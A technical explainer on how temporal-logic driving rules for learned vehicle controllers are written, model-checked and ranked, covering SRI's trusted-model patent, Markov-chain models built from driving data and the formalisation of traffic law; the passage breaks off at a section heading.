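# Temporal driving constraints for learned vehicle controllers, and how they are checked before deployment

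## What a temporal driving constraint is and what the check decides

A temporal driving constraint is a rule about what a vehicle must do over a stretch of time, written as a logical formula that a computer can check. In an example from 2016 work at the research institute SRI International, a self-driving car that comes up behind a slow truck must change lane or reduce speed with a probability above 0.99.

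The rule applies to a learned controller. A controller is the part of a driving system that chooses actions, such as steering left, braking or holding speed. Engineers can write one by hand, but a learned controller gets its behaviour from training, in which an algorithm adjusts it until it imitates recorded driving or earns a high reward in simulation. No engineer wrote a line of code that makes it brake behind a truck, so reading the code won't show whether it will. Engineers can instead build a probabilistic model of how the controller behaves and use it to calculate how likely the rule is to hold.

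That kind of calculation, probabilistic model checking, is older than its use on learned systems. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, trace it to the 1980s, when computer scientists wanted to establish that randomised algorithms were correct, and they list later uses on airbags, pacemakers and spacecraft. They still count the integration of machine-learning components among the field's challenges. The SRI group's idea was to take a model that an algorithm had learned from data, check it, and, if it failed, alter the model or the data until it passed. Ghosh, Lincoln and colleagues, in *Trusted Machine Learning for Probabilistic Models*, set this out in a short workshop paper. The authors were Shalini Ghosh, Patrick Lincoln and Ashish Tiwari of SRI and Xiaojin Zhu of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and to the best of their knowledge nobody had built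 temporal logic constraints into machine-learning models before. SRI filed a provisional patent application in June 2016. The resulting US patent, SRI International's *Systems and methods for machine learning using a trusted model*, dates from January 2021. (The workshop paper has a slow car in front; in the patent it is a truck.)

### Rules about a moment and rules about a sequence

A state is a description of the car and its surroundings at one moment, such as the lane, the speed, and the gap to the vehicle ahead. A predicate is a statement that is true or false of a single state, such as "the speed is below 50". A trace is a sequence of states from a recording or a simulation.

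A single speedometer reading shows whether the speed is below 50, but the slow-truck rule can't always be checked from one state. If the car is still in its lane at full speed with the truck ahead, we can't tell whether it has broken the rule, because it may brake at the next step. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) define a computer program's execution as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences. A program has the property if every sequence it can produce belongs to the set. If an execution stops, they repeat its final state forever. So if the car's execution stops with the car behind the truck, and the car has never slowed or moved over, its trace repeats that state forever and fails the rule.

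Temporal logic is a notation for properties of this sort. In 1977, Amir Pnueli proposed its linear form for checking computer programs. The definitions in the table come from *The P operator*, a page in the manual for PRISM, the model-checking program that the SRI researchers used. The driving sentences are illustrations.

| Operator | A trace satisfies it when | Driving sentence |
|---|---|---|
| next, $X\,a$ | $a$ is true in the second state | At the next step the brake lights are on. |
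| eventually, $F\,a$ | $a$ is true in some state | At some point the car changes lane or reduces speed. |
| always, $G\,a$ | $a$ is true in every state | The car stays on the road. |
| until, $a\,U\,b$ | $b$ is true in some state and $a$ is true in all states before it | The car keeps its lane until the next lane is clear. |

"Until" is stricter here than in ordinary English, because the second event has to happen. If the next lane never clears, a car that waits in its own lane fails the formula. PRISM also has a "weak until", which that car would satisfy. Someone translating a sentence from a traffic code can easily choose the wrong one.

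Every operator in the table except "next" can carry a time limit. For example, $F^{\leq 5}\,a$ means that $a$ becomes true within five steps. In the models relevant here, the limit is measured in steps, not seconds, so the actual time allowed on the road depends on how much time each step represents.

The time limit bears on the distinction between safety and liveness, which is used throughout the literature. Informally, a safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Alpern and Schneider made both definitions exact. An execution that violates a safety property does so at an identifiable point, and nothing afterwards can repair the violation. A liveness property has no such point, because every execution so far can still be continued in a way that satisfies the property. For example, "the car never leaves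 the road" is a safety property, while "the car eventually crosses the intersection" is a liveness property. "Until" combines the two, since the car must not leave its lane too early (safety) and the lane must eventually be clear (liveness). Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

The SRI documents classify the slow-truck rule differently. The workshop paper and a 2018 follow-up by Ghosh, Jha and colleagues, *Model, Data and Reward Repair*, call it a safety property, while the patent lists it under liveness. The patent is right by the 1985 definitions, because a car that has followed the truck for an hour may still brake in the next second. This is also a weakness in the rule, since no drive of finite length can break it. Adding a deadline makes it a safety property. Once the car has gone, say, ten steps without moving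 over or slowing down, $F^{\leq 10}$ is false and no later braking can make it true. Both the patent and the 2018 paper mention that a working controller would use time-bounded versions.

### From one trace to a probability

A trace either satisfies the slow-truck formula or does not. The figure of 0.99 concerns the full set of traces the controller might produce, and defining it requires a model that assigns probabilities to those traces.

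The simplest such model is a Markov chain. It consists of a set of states and, for each state, fixed probabilities of moving to each possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the present state, whatever came before. In notation, a chain is

$$M = (S, s_0, P, L), \qquad \sum_{s'} P(s,s') = 1 \text{ for every } s,$$

where $S$ is the set of states, $s_0$ the starting state, $P(s,s')$ the probability of going from $s$ to $s'$, and $L$ a labelling that lists the predicates true in each state. The labels tie the chain to the formula. In SRI's lane-change chain, for example, "changedLane" is a label on the two states in which the car has arrived in another lane.

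A Markov decision process, or MDP, adds a choice of action. In each state the controller picks an action $a$, and the action determines the probabilities of what follows:

$$P(s' \mid s, a).$$

The randomness then represents things the controller can't control, such as other road users or a noisy sensor, and the choice of action represents the controller itself. A policy is a way of choosing actions. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021) points out that under any one policy the behaviour of an MDP is fully probabilistic, so every event has a definite probability.

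Probabilistic computation tree logic, or PCTL, puts a probability bound around a temporal formula. Its basic form is

$$\phi = \Pr\nolimits_{\sim b}[\,\psi\,], \qquad \sim\; \in \{<, \leq, >, \geq\},$$

where $\psi$ is a formula about a single trace and $b$ a number between 0 and 1. The slow-truck rule becomes

$$\Pr\nolimits_{>0.99}[\,F(\mathit{changedLane} \lor \mathit{reducedSpeed})\,].$$

The formula is true of the model if the traces that begin in $s_0$ and satisfy the bracketed part have a total probability above 0.99. Each trace represents one drive, so no single drive can confirm or refute the formula. If encounters matched the model exactly, the formula could hold even if the car neither moved over nor slowed down in an average of just under ten out of every thousand. Not all of these would be crashes, because the lane-change controller in SRI's example is one part of a larger control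 system.

The formula has no term for the truck because, in SRI International's design, the lane-change module starts only when the car gets too close to a vehicle ahead, so the starting state of the chain already represents the encounter. A rule for a whole journey would need a predicate for the truck, as in $G(\mathit{slowTruck} \to F(\mathit{changedLane} \lor \mathit{reducedSpeed}))$, which requires that whenever there is a slow truck ahead, the car eventually changes lanes or slows down.

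A Markov chain has one probability to compare with the bound. An MDP has one for each policy, and by the usual convention, which PRISM follows, the formula holds only if every policy meets the bound. This is a strict test for a trained controller, which could fail because of choices it never makes. If the controller's policy is known, using it to fix the MDP's choices reduces the MDP to a Markov chain. The convention makes more sense when the choices represent something hostile or unknown.

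One can also search for a policy under which the formula holds. Kwiatkowska and colleagues call this strategy synthesis, as distinct from verification. SRI's method starts with verification of an existing model and, if that model does not satisfy the formula, looks for a nearby one that does.

### Two meanings of "before the controller acts"

Claim 18 of the patent describes a temporal driving constraint as one that "must be satisfied before the autonomous vehicle controller can perform an action". The constraint is a condition for releasing a model to the controller. The claimed steps are to train a probabilistic model of the controller, determine whether the model satisfies the constraint, and only then provide the model for the controller's use. The check therefore takes place during development, not in the car before each manoeuvre, and the claim includes no further test of individual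 actions once the controller has the model.

Runtime methods instead use a monitor or a shield on the vehicle to test proposed actions against the constraint as they come up. In the patent's background section, SRI International argues against such wrappers, saying that they generally have high run-time overhead, may introduce delay and may lead to larger safety margins than necessary, and that for complex controllers there may be no useful bounds at all. The section gives no measurements, and a patent applicant has an incentive to criticize the alternatives. Still, these drawbacks are plausible, and a check before release avoids them.

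The drawback of a release check is that it examines a model, whereas a runtime guard works from the car's actual state, or at least the sensors' estimate of it. The two also need different formulas. A guard can't enforce a bare "eventually", because there is no moment at which the car has definitely broken the rule, and it can't tell from a single drive whether a probability bound of 0.99 holds. It needs a deadline or a prohibition. A vehicle can have both a release check and a guard, but an engineer who wants to use the slow-truck rule in both will need two formulas for the same English sentence.

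### The release loop

The procedure in the patent runs as follows.

1. A user states the constraint, as a formula or in plain English. In the second case a tool by the name of ARSENAL converts the sentence into logic.
2. A learning algorithm trains the model on an initial set of data.
3. A model checker tests the model against the constraint, and the system computes a "trust score".
4. If the score is above a threshold, the controller receives the model as a "trusted model".
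5. If the score is below the threshold, the system repairs the model, the training data or the reward function, trains again and returns to step 3.
6. If no repair could raise the score far enough, the system sends a notice that no further modification is possible and that the model is "not trusted".

SRI International describes the trust score in two different ways. In one, the score is based on the probability that the model will satisfy the constraint within a set tolerance of risk. In the other, it is the percentage of constraints the model satisfies, so a model that satisfies all of them scores 100 and a model that satisfies half scores 50. This percentage is a poor measure of danger because it ignores how serious each violation is. A controller that meets nine constraints out of ten scores 90 whether the tenth concerns a late turn signal or a collision, and with a threshold of 85 it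 would be deployed as trusted in both cases.

An operator can set the threshold, or it can come from regulations for the application (aviation, for example, limits failures per hour for safety-critical systems) or from a cost-benefit analysis. Individual constraints can also allow exceptions. In the patent's example, the car may exceed a speed limit for a certain period while legally passing a slow vehicle, and the model checker takes this exception into account.

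The "not trusted" outcome is probably the most useful part of the design, because it lets the loop end without passing the controller. The user may then adjust the constraints and try again, which is reasonable if the original constraints were impossible to satisfy but worrying if they were merely hard. A controller can therefore be labelled "trusted" and reach the road either because its driving improved or because the constraints were weakened, so a reader would want to see the formula and threshold behind the label.

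### What a pass means

A pass means that the model satisfies the formula, written $M \models \phi$. PRISM returns true or false for the model's starting state when given a bounded formula such as the slow-truck rule, and returns the probability itself when a question mark replaces the bound. Both answers cover every trace the model can produce, including those that no test drive contained, which is the main advantage over counting failures in test drives. According to the patent, though, the procedure yields a guarantee when it terminates, and "under certain assumptions".

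To get from the model to a car on a road takes three further assumptions, and the calculation tests none of them.

The formula has to express the rule that people had in mind. In the slow-truck formula, "changedLane" is true as soon as the car has arrived in another lane, whether or not there was room for it. A car that swerves into a motorcyclist therefore satisfies the formula, as does one that taps the brake once and then speeds up towards the truck.

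The model has to describe both the controller and its surroundings. SRI's lane-change chain has states for moving left, moving right and staying put, but none for a vehicle in the next lane. A model checker cannot find a collision with something the model leaves out. The transition probabilities are also estimates, and small errors in them could change whether the model meets a bound of 0.99.

The road also has to resemble the model. The SRI researchers learned their chain from simulated car traces. If real trucks brake harder than simulated ones, or real drivers close gaps that simulated drivers would leave open, the probability on the road will differ from the one in the model and may not meet the 0.99 threshold.

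## Writing a driving rule as a formula

A release check compares a model with a formula, so a mistake in the formula affects the result. Many of these mistakes arise because legislators write the traffic code for drivers, who can judge what a "sufficient distance" is, while a computer needs a number.

### From the legal sentence to the formula

Germany's road traffic regulation, the StVO, requires a driver behind another vehicle to "keep a sufficient distance", enough to stop safely even if the vehicle in front suddenly brakes. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, give a method for turning sentences like this into logic. They split a rule into a premise (when it applies) and a conclusion (what the driver must then do). They then look for exceptions elsewhere in the code and add each one to the premise in negated form. The result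 has the shape

$$G(\text{premise} \to \text{conclusion}),$$

which means that whenever the premise is true, the conclusion has to be true as well. For following distance, the premise is that another vehicle is ahead in the same lane, and the conclusion is that the gap is sufficient.

"Sufficient" now has to become a predicate that a program can evaluate from speeds and positions. A simple version assumes that both vehicles can brake equally hard:

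$$d_{\text{safe}} = v\,\delta + \frac{v^2 - v_f^2}{2a},$$

where $v$ is the car's own speed, $v_f$ the speed of the vehicle in front, $\delta$ the reaction time and $a$ the deceleration under full braking. If both vehicles travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and the reaction time is one second, the safe distance is 20 metres. Esterle and colleagues use one second too, but they point out that the maximum deceleration has no clear definition and may change with the road surface.

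Other terms are even less precise. The StVO allows overtaking only at a "substantially higher" speed. A German court set the minimum difference for trucks at 10 km/h, and Esterle and colleagues applied that figure to cars because they had no other. The code relaxes several rules in dense traffic but doesn't define density in a way a vehicle could measure, so they counted traffic as dense when a car had at least eight others within 20 metres. The code doesn't define overtaking either, but court rulings count passing a vehicle as overtaking even if the driver doesn't return to the original lane.

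The distance rule also needs an exception. When another driver pulls in close ahead, the gap is too short through no fault of the car behind, and a literal formula would put that car in breach at once. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, use a version that gives the car time to recover. With shortened predicate names, it reads

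$$G\big((\mathit{sameLane} \land \mathit{inFront} \land \neg O_{[0,10]}(\mathit{cutIn} \land O_{[1,1]}\neg\mathit{cutIn})) \to \mathit{safeDistance}\big).$$

The operator $O$, "once", refers to earlier steps. $O_{[1,1]}\neg\mathit{cutIn}$ means that one step ago the other vehicle was not cutting in, so the inner bracket is true only at the step where a cut-in begins. $O_{[0,10]}$ is true if such a step occurred within the last ten steps, and the negation then switches the rule off. One step lasts 0.2 seconds in their planner, so the car has two seconds to restore the gap.

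The inner condition, which is easy to overlook, starts the two seconds at the beginning of the cut-in, so the exemption can run out while the other car is still moving over. Without it, the two seconds would run from the end of the cut-in, and a four-second lane change would suspend the rule for about six seconds. It isn't clear from the German sentence which version is fairer.

### What each logic can state

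The cut-in rule needs operators with time limits, which some temporal logics lack. The first three examples in the table follow *Formal Methods to Comply with Rules of the Road in Autonomous Driving* by Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues, and the fourth is the slow-truck rule.

| Logic | What it can state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Linear temporal logic (LTL) | The order of events | $G(\mathit{pedestrianOnRoad} \to (\mathit{slowDown}\ U\ \mathit{pedestrianOnSidewalk}))$ |
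| Metric temporal logic (MTL) | Order with time limits, in the past or the future | $\mathit{slowDown}\ U_{[0,5]}\ \mathit{stopped}$ |
| Signal temporal logic (STL) | Time limits on real-valued signals such as speed | $G_{[0,T]}(v < v_{\max})$ |
| PCTL | A probability bound on a temporal formula | $\Pr_{>0.99}[F(\mathit{changedLane} \lor \mathit{reducedSpeed})]$ |

MTL and STL overlap in practice. Both can measure how far a trace is from breaking a rule, and although STL was meant for continuous signals, Halder and colleagues use it with discrete steps. Mehdipour and colleagues found STL to be the preferred logic for rules of the road, largely because that measure gives an optimiser a quantity to work with instead of a yes-or-no answer.

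PCTL is the only one of the four that describes a whole model rather than a single drive. Its operators also cannot refer to the past, so an engineer checking the cut-in rule on a Markov chain would have to record that history in the states, for example as a counter of the steps since the last cut-in.

None of the four has a built-in notion of place, so *left of* and *in front of* are ordinary predicates that somebody has to program. *Hybrid Spatiotemporal Logic for Automotive Applications* (Tulcan, Bohrer and colleagues, 2026) adds names for individual vehicles and operators that move the point of view one cell forward, back, left or right on a grid.

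### Robustness, or by how much

Robustness in STL is a number that is positive when a trace satisfies a formula and negative when it violates it. For a predicate of the form $p \geq 0$, the robustness is the value of $p$. The rest follows from a few rules:

$$\rho(\neg\varphi) = -\rho(\varphi), \qquad \rho(\varphi_1 \land \varphi_2) = \min(\rho(\varphi_1), \rho(\varphi_2)),$$

$$\rho(G_I\,\varphi, t) = \min_{t' \in t+I} \rho(\varphi, t'), \qquad \rho(F_I\,\varphi, t) = \max_{t' \in t+I} \rho(\varphi, t').$$

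"Always" takes the worst moment and "eventually" the best.

Suppose another car, travelling at a steady 20 m/s, cuts in six metres ahead of ours, and we slow down gently. The table applies the distance formula above with a reaction time of one second and a deceleration of 8 m/s². All the numbers are illustrative.

| Seconds since cut-in | Own speed (m/s) | Gap (m) | Safe distance (m) | Margin (m) |
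|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 6.0 | 20.0 | −14.0 |
| 1 | 18 | 7.0 | 13.3 | −6.3 |
| 2 | 17 | 9.5 | 10.1 | −0.6 |
| 3 | 17 | 12.5 | 10.1 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 17 | 15.5 | 10.1 | 5.4 |

If the rule has no exception, its robustness is the smallest margin, −14.0 metres. A recovery time of two seconds excludes the first three rows and raises the robustness to 2.4 metres. With a recovery time of one second, the third row counts and the robustness is −0.6 metres, so whether the same driving satisfies the rule depends on the recovery time an engineer chose. These calculations treat the lane and cut-in predicates as simply true or false, so a row outside the premise never sets the minimum.

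Because "always" keeps only the worst moment, robustness gives the same value to a car that strays half a metre over a line for one second and a car that stays there for a minute. When a formula requires both a distance rule and a speed rule, the minimum also compares metres with metres per second. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides each predicate by a typical scale to avoid comparing different units. This keeps the sign the same, but the size of the value then depends on the chosen scales.

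### Trying the formula on recorded traffic

It makes sense to check how well human drivers satisfy a formula before requiring a controller to satisfy it. Esterle and colleagues wrote LTL formulas for German dual carriageways and replayed recordings from two merging sites, one German and one Chinese, in INTERACTION, a public dataset of dense traffic. A program turned each formula into a monitor that checked every vehicle at every time step.

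About 1% of vehicles at the German site and more than 2% at the Chinese site broke the zipper merging rule, which requires cars from two lanes to take turns where one lane ends. Drivers failed to keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead about 8% of the time at the German site and 4% at the Chinese site. At both sites, roughly one lane change in four left too little room for the vehicle behind. Drivers at the Chinese site overtook without the required speed advantage much more often than those at the German site, possibly because regulations, habits or traffic differ.

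These figures come from places where vehicles crowd together, so they shouldn't be read as rates for ordinary motorway driving. The distance rule had no exception for cut-ins. Its premise was "true", which means it applied unconditionally, so some of the 8% may be drivers whom another car had just cut off.

The test is at least as useful for checking the formulas as for checking the drivers. The replay helped the researchers find errors in their predicates, and they note that a violation rate near 100% would probably mean the formula is wrong. The drivers' violations also matter for learned controllers, because a controller trained to imitate drivers who leave too little room in a quarter of their lane changes may well do the same.

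The most extensive work on German rules comes from a group at the Technical University of Munich. For *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020) drew on the StVO, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic and court decisions, because national traffic law alone doesn't contain enough detail. The group later encoded right of way and traffic lights at intersections in MTL, according to the survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025). Encoding a whole traffic code is laborious, so researchers tend to start with a subset such as motorway driving. Some of the StVO can't be encoded consistently. Esterle and colleagues found that it gives traffic on the main carriageway the right of way but also obliges that traffic to let merging cars in by turns, without making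 either rule an exception to the other.

### Formulas that mean something else

A formula can be grammatical and pass every test, yet still not express the rule its author intended. In one common case, the premise is rarely true. The premise of Esterle and colleagues' safe lane-change rule, for example, is true only at the instant a car crosses the lane boundary. The violation rate was close to zero when measured over the whole recording, but about 25% when measured only over the moments when the premise was true. A controller that never changed lane would satisfy the formula, so a report of "no violations" means little without a count of how often the rule applied.

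An "eventually" without a deadline is almost as empty, for the reason given earlier: no finite drive can break it. (A deadline also changes the probability that a model checker calculates.)

Misplaced or missing brackets can do just as much damage. The slow-truck rule for a whole journey was $G(\mathit{slowTruck} \to F(\mathit{changedLane} \lor \mathit{reducedSpeed}))$. If the bracket closes one term too early, the rule becomes $(G\,\mathit{slowTruck}) \to F(\mathit{changedLane} \lor \mathit{reducedSpeed})$, which constrains the car only if there is a slow truck ahead at every moment of the journey. An empty stretch of road at the start is then enough to satisfy the formula, whatever the car does later. One of the published rules has a similar problem. In the table by Esterle and colleagues, the premise of the ban on passing on the right ends with "not built-up or motorway", without brackets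 around the two terms. The legal text makes the intended reading clear, but "and" conventionally binds more tightly than "or", so a program given only the formula would apply the ban everywhere on a motorway, including the acceleration lanes and dense traffic that the law exempts.

Tulcan and colleagues list formulas in their own logic that look equivalent but aren't. For example, "at the truck's position, there will eventually be roadworks" refers to where the truck is now, whereas "eventually, there will be roadworks at the truck's position" refers to where the truck will be at that later time.

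Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested whether people notice such errors by reading the formula. They recruited 62 adults, 13 of whom rated themselves as familiar with formal methods. Each participant saw 30 situations from a capture-the-flag game on a grid, each with an STL specification for the blue team's plans, shown as a raw formula, English text or a decision tree. Participants had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win the game for blue. If not, they had to say whether no plan could satisfy it or whether some plans that satisfied it would let blue lose.

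Participants were right 45% of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned toward that answer. They did well on valid specifications but were wrong more often than right on those that allowed blue to lose, which is the dangerous kind of error in a safety check. People preferred the English version, but it didn't measurably help. Those familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

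The study tested people on a flag game rather than motorway driving, and Siu and colleagues themselves decline to apply their numbers to real validation work. Halder and colleagues respond that in engineering practice experts write the specifications, or algorithms derive them from data. I don't think this solves the problem, because the familiar participants also made plenty of mistakes, and people still have to read formulas derived from data. In a literature search, Siu and colleagues found 25 relevant papers that claimed formal specifications were interpretable, none of which had tested the claim on people. One of their suggestions, which is easy to adopt, is to show reviewers example runs next to the formula. For the cut-in rule, these could include a run in which the car recovers in time and one in which it doesn't.

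### Translation by language models

Writing formulas by hand takes time and expertise, so researchers have tried using large language models. In *TR2MTL*, Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke (2024) collected 50 traffic rules from the StVO and the Vienna Convention and wrote an MTL formula for each. Their prompt included a template of the logic and two worked examples. GPT-4 translated 73% of the rules correctly when the examples included step-by-step reasoning and 44% when they didn't. GPT-3.5 reached 67% and 40%. The weakest of the three open models reached only 23% with the reasoning. Both GPT models were 2023 versions, so the scores are out of date, but the kinds of error are still informative.

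All of GPT-4's formulas were grammatical. Its most common mistake was a wrong logical connective, followed by a wrong predicate. Legal wording makes connective mistakes easy. For example, a rule that begins "at roundabouts and crossroads" applies at either, so the "and" has to become an "or" in the formula, and only the GPT models made this change. A parser can't catch the mistake, because both versions are grammatical MTL.

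The researchers also did part of the hardest work themselves, by replacing vague phrases in the rules with concrete ones before giving the text to the models. For example, the StVO allows only a speed at which the driver has constant control of the vehicle, and the dataset replaces phrases like this with something such as a speed below the maximum limit. On an icy road, a speed below the limit can still be too fast for the driver to keep control. The 73% therefore measures translation of rules from which a person had already removed much of the vagueness.

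To check the output, the team ran each translation five times and took the majority answer. They passed that answer through a parser and compared it by hand with the reference formula. They also generated driving traces that obeyed or broke the rules and tested the formulas on them. The traces are probably the most useful check in practice, since somebody with a new rule won't have a reference formula to compare against.

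In a more recent system by Zeng and colleagues, a language model drafts an STL specification of a dangerous traffic situation from a description, and a type checker sends errors back for repair. Each clause must name the vehicle whose motion it may change and the vehicles it may read. This lets the type checker reject a draft in which the car under test reacts to an attack before the attack begins, a mistake an ordinary parser would miss. A generator then produces traffic that matches the specification, and a judge independent of the specification decides whether the scenario is valid. From descriptions, the system produced at least one valid scenario for 11 of 16 pre-crash types.

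That result can't be compared with the 73% because it covers the whole system and requires only one success per type. The specifications also describe tests, which can fail harmlessly, whereas a mistranslated traffic law would become the standard a release has to meet.

A system can also apply a driving law without translating it into logic. The survey by Manas, Keser and Knoll describes an experimental system that looks up the applicable law and has a language model advise the vehicle's planner, for instance to stop for a school bus with flashing lights. Without a formula, however, a model checker cannot verify that the vehicle follows the law.

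### When the rules conflict

A car comes up behind a broken-down vehicle on a road with a solid centre line. It can obey the lane rule and stay where it is, or it can cross the line and get past. A formula that joins the requirement to obey the lane rule and the requirement to get past with "and" is false in either case.

One remedy is to write the exception into the rule, as SRI International's patent does for a car that speeds while legally passing a slow vehicle. With a limit of ten seconds, the speed rule could read

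$$G\big(v > v_{\max} \to (\mathit{passing} \land F_{[0,10]}(v \leq v_{\max}))\big).$$

A driving rule written as a formula is precise, but someone has to foresee each case, and Halder and colleagues think it is often intractable to list every combination of rules that might conflict.

The alternative is to rank the rules and break the least important one. Halder and colleagues compare candidate paths lexicographically, which means they compare violations of the highest-ranked rule first and use the next rule only to break a tie. For the broken-down vehicle, they rank avoiding collisions first, progress second and staying in lane third, and grade each violation in whole levels, with 0 for none. The best path passes the obstacle and returns to its lane, scoring (0, 1, 1). A path that passes but stays out of its lane scores (0, 1, 2), one with no lane violation but little progress scores (0,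 5, 0), and one that collides scores (1, 4, 0).

The scores use levels because, with exact values, a difference of 0.001 in a higher rule would outweigh any difference in the rules below it. Levels also let the planner pack the scores into a single binary number, with the most important rule in the leading digits. The four paths become 5, 6, 20 and 48, and an ordinary optimiser can look for the smallest. However, two violations in the same level count as equal, so the planner may satisfy a lower rule by breaking a higher one slightly more than it has to.

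The planner also has to measure how long a violation lasts, because a path that returns to its lane and one that doesn't can have the same worst moment. Halder and colleagues therefore add a term for duration. In a simulated intersection where an ambulance came up from behind, the car moved aside and then returned to its lane. When the planner used a measure based on time alone, the car drove off the road and didn't come back.

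The planner was tested with twelve ranked rules on 1,750 simulated scenarios. The standard method, which optimises one rule after another, failed to find a solution in 51.3% of them. In the rest, the two methods produced nearly identical results, but the standard method took 4.9 seconds on average and the planner took 0.38. Even 0.38 seconds is longer than the 0.2-second step at which the simulated car updates its plan, and the planner has yet to be tested on real roads. Because the planner breaks rules on purpose, a human operator or an automatic verifier should approve the manoeuvre. Without approval, the car falls back on a manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision.

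A lawyer might object that the ranking settles legal questions that nobody has argued, and the list of twelve rules supports that objection. Staying in lane is sixth, giving way to vehicles with priority at an intersection is seventh, and keeping to the schedule is last. If no collision or other higher rule were at stake, a car that had to choose would enter the intersection in front of a vehicle with priority rather than put a wheel over the lane boundary. It would also wait behind a broken-down vehicle, because no rule that rewards getting past ranks above staying in lane. In the simpler example with three rules, the car does the opposite and passes. Mehdipour and colleagues report no consensus on how far automated vehicles should follow prioritised rules of this kind.

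But every planner has to make such choices, and a ranked list makes them visible. The usual alternative is to add up all violations using numerical weights, which Halder and colleagues point out depend heavily on the scenario and are easy to misread. A traffic lawyer who couldn't judge a weight of 0.37 could still tell that the sixth and seventh rules on a list are in the wrong order.

I find this convincing for the order of the rules but less so for the numbers used to scale each violation level. Those scales, like the predicate definitions, are in the planner's source code, where a lawyer is unlikely to look. Lawyers are also seldom consulted. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff reviewed earlier formalisations, from safe distance to general intersections, and found only two that had taken court decisions and feedback from lawyers into account.

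## Building a probabilistic model from driving data

To build a Markov chain for checking the slow-truck rule, engineers decide which states to distinguish and label each state with the predicates that are true in it. They then go through the recorded traces, count the moves from each state to each other state, and divide by the total number of moves out of the first state. If $N(s,s')$ is the number of moves from $s$ to $s'$, the estimated probability is

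$$\hat P(s,s') = \frac{N(s,s')}{\sum_{u} N(s,u)}.$$

If cars in the traces began to move left 100 times and completed the move 89 times, the estimated probability of that transition is 0.89. This is the maximum likelihood estimate, the value that makes the recorded data most probable.

A short program can do the counting. Choosing the states is harder. It is also harder to work out what the resulting probabilities describe, because a trace records the combined effect of the controller, the vehicle, other drivers and the sensors.

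### The lane-change chain

The chain that Ghosh and colleagues use for their slow-vehicle example has seven states.

| State | Meaning | Labels | Next state and probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| S0 | Start, behind the slow vehicle | keepSpeed, keepLane | S1 0.49, S2 0.49, S3 0.02 |
| S1 | Moving to the left lane | keepSpeed, changingLane | S5 0.89, S4 0.10, S3 0.01 |
| S2 | Moving to the right lane | keepSpeed, changingLane | S6 0.78, S4 0.20, S3 0.02 |
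| S3 | Same lane, same speed | keepSpeed, keepLane | S4 0.90, S3 0.10 |
| S4 | Same lane, reduced speed | reducedSpeed, keepLane | stays in S4 |
| S5 | Moved to the left lane | changedLane | stays in S5 |
| S6 | Moved to the right lane | changedLane | stays in S6 |

S0 and S3 have the same labels, but the chain needs both because the car nearly always tries to change lane from S0 and never tries to from S3.

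The probabilities in the table are a reconstruction. One check on them is the formula that Ghosh and colleagues obtained for the probability that the car eventually reduces its speed, which has a constant term of 0.1817. The table gives the same number:

$$0.49\,(0.10 + 0.01) + 0.49\,(0.20 + 0.02) + 0.02 = 0.1817.$$

The chain counts every car that reaches S3 as one that eventually slows down. The formula's remaining terms, which describe the effect of repairs, also match the chain if one repair shifts probability from both lane changes to S3 and the other shifts it from completing a lane change to slowing down. But other chains would produce the same formula, because it fixes only certain sums of probabilities. The individual values come from eight weighted traces listed in the patent. If the diagram of the chain in the workshop paper differs from the table, the diagram takes precedence.

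The patent's list needs correcting before it fits.

| Trace | Weight in the patent | Weight that fits the chain |
|---|---|---|
| S0, S1, S5 | 87.22 | 87.22 |
| S0, S1, S4 | 98 | 9.8 |
| S0, S1, S3 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| S0, S2, S6 | 76.44 | 76.44 |
| S0, S2, S4 | 19.6 | 19.6 |
| S0, S2, S3 | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| S0, S3, S4 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| S0, S3, S3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The 98 should almost certainly be 9.8, with the decimal point misplaced. With 9.8, the three traces that begin with a move to the left have a total weight of 98, the same as the three that begin with a move to the right. With 98, more than half of the attempts to move left would end in slowing down, compared with 10% in the chain. SRI International repeats the figure in a later formula for repairing the data, so the error affects more than the list. The last two weights are half what the chain requires. Their ratio is still nine to one,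 so the probabilities out of S3 are unchanged, but the probability of going from S0 to S3 would be 0.01 instead of 0.02. With all three corrections, the weights add up to 200 and give every probability in the table.

The weights are probably not counts of simulated drives, because 87.22 is not a whole number. It is exactly 89% of 98, so someone seems to have calculated the weights from the probabilities. Ghosh and colleagues don't say how many simulated traces they used.

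### What the probabilities describe

The 0.49 probability of moving from S0 to S1 mostly reflects the controller's choice. The 0.89 probability of completing the move is harder to interpret because it combines three possible causes of failure: the controller may change its decision, the car may respond slowly, or another driver may close the gap. The 0.89 would fall in denser traffic even with an identical controller, so the chain describes this controller only in the traffic of one simulator.

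Separate models avoid some of this mixing. In a lane-change project listed on the *automated driving* page of CPS-VO, a website for research into computer-controlled physical systems, researchers trained one Markov model of traffic patterns and another of how vehicles respond to them. They then combined the two in an MDP, so an engineer can replace the traffic model without changing the rest.

The random part of the model can also represent a person inside the car. *Blending Participatory Design and Artificial Awareness for Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses simple Markov chains to model how people changed their preferred level of automation as a driving scenario progressed. Such a chain may help predict when somebody will take back control, but it does not model whether the car stays in its lane.

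### Rare transitions

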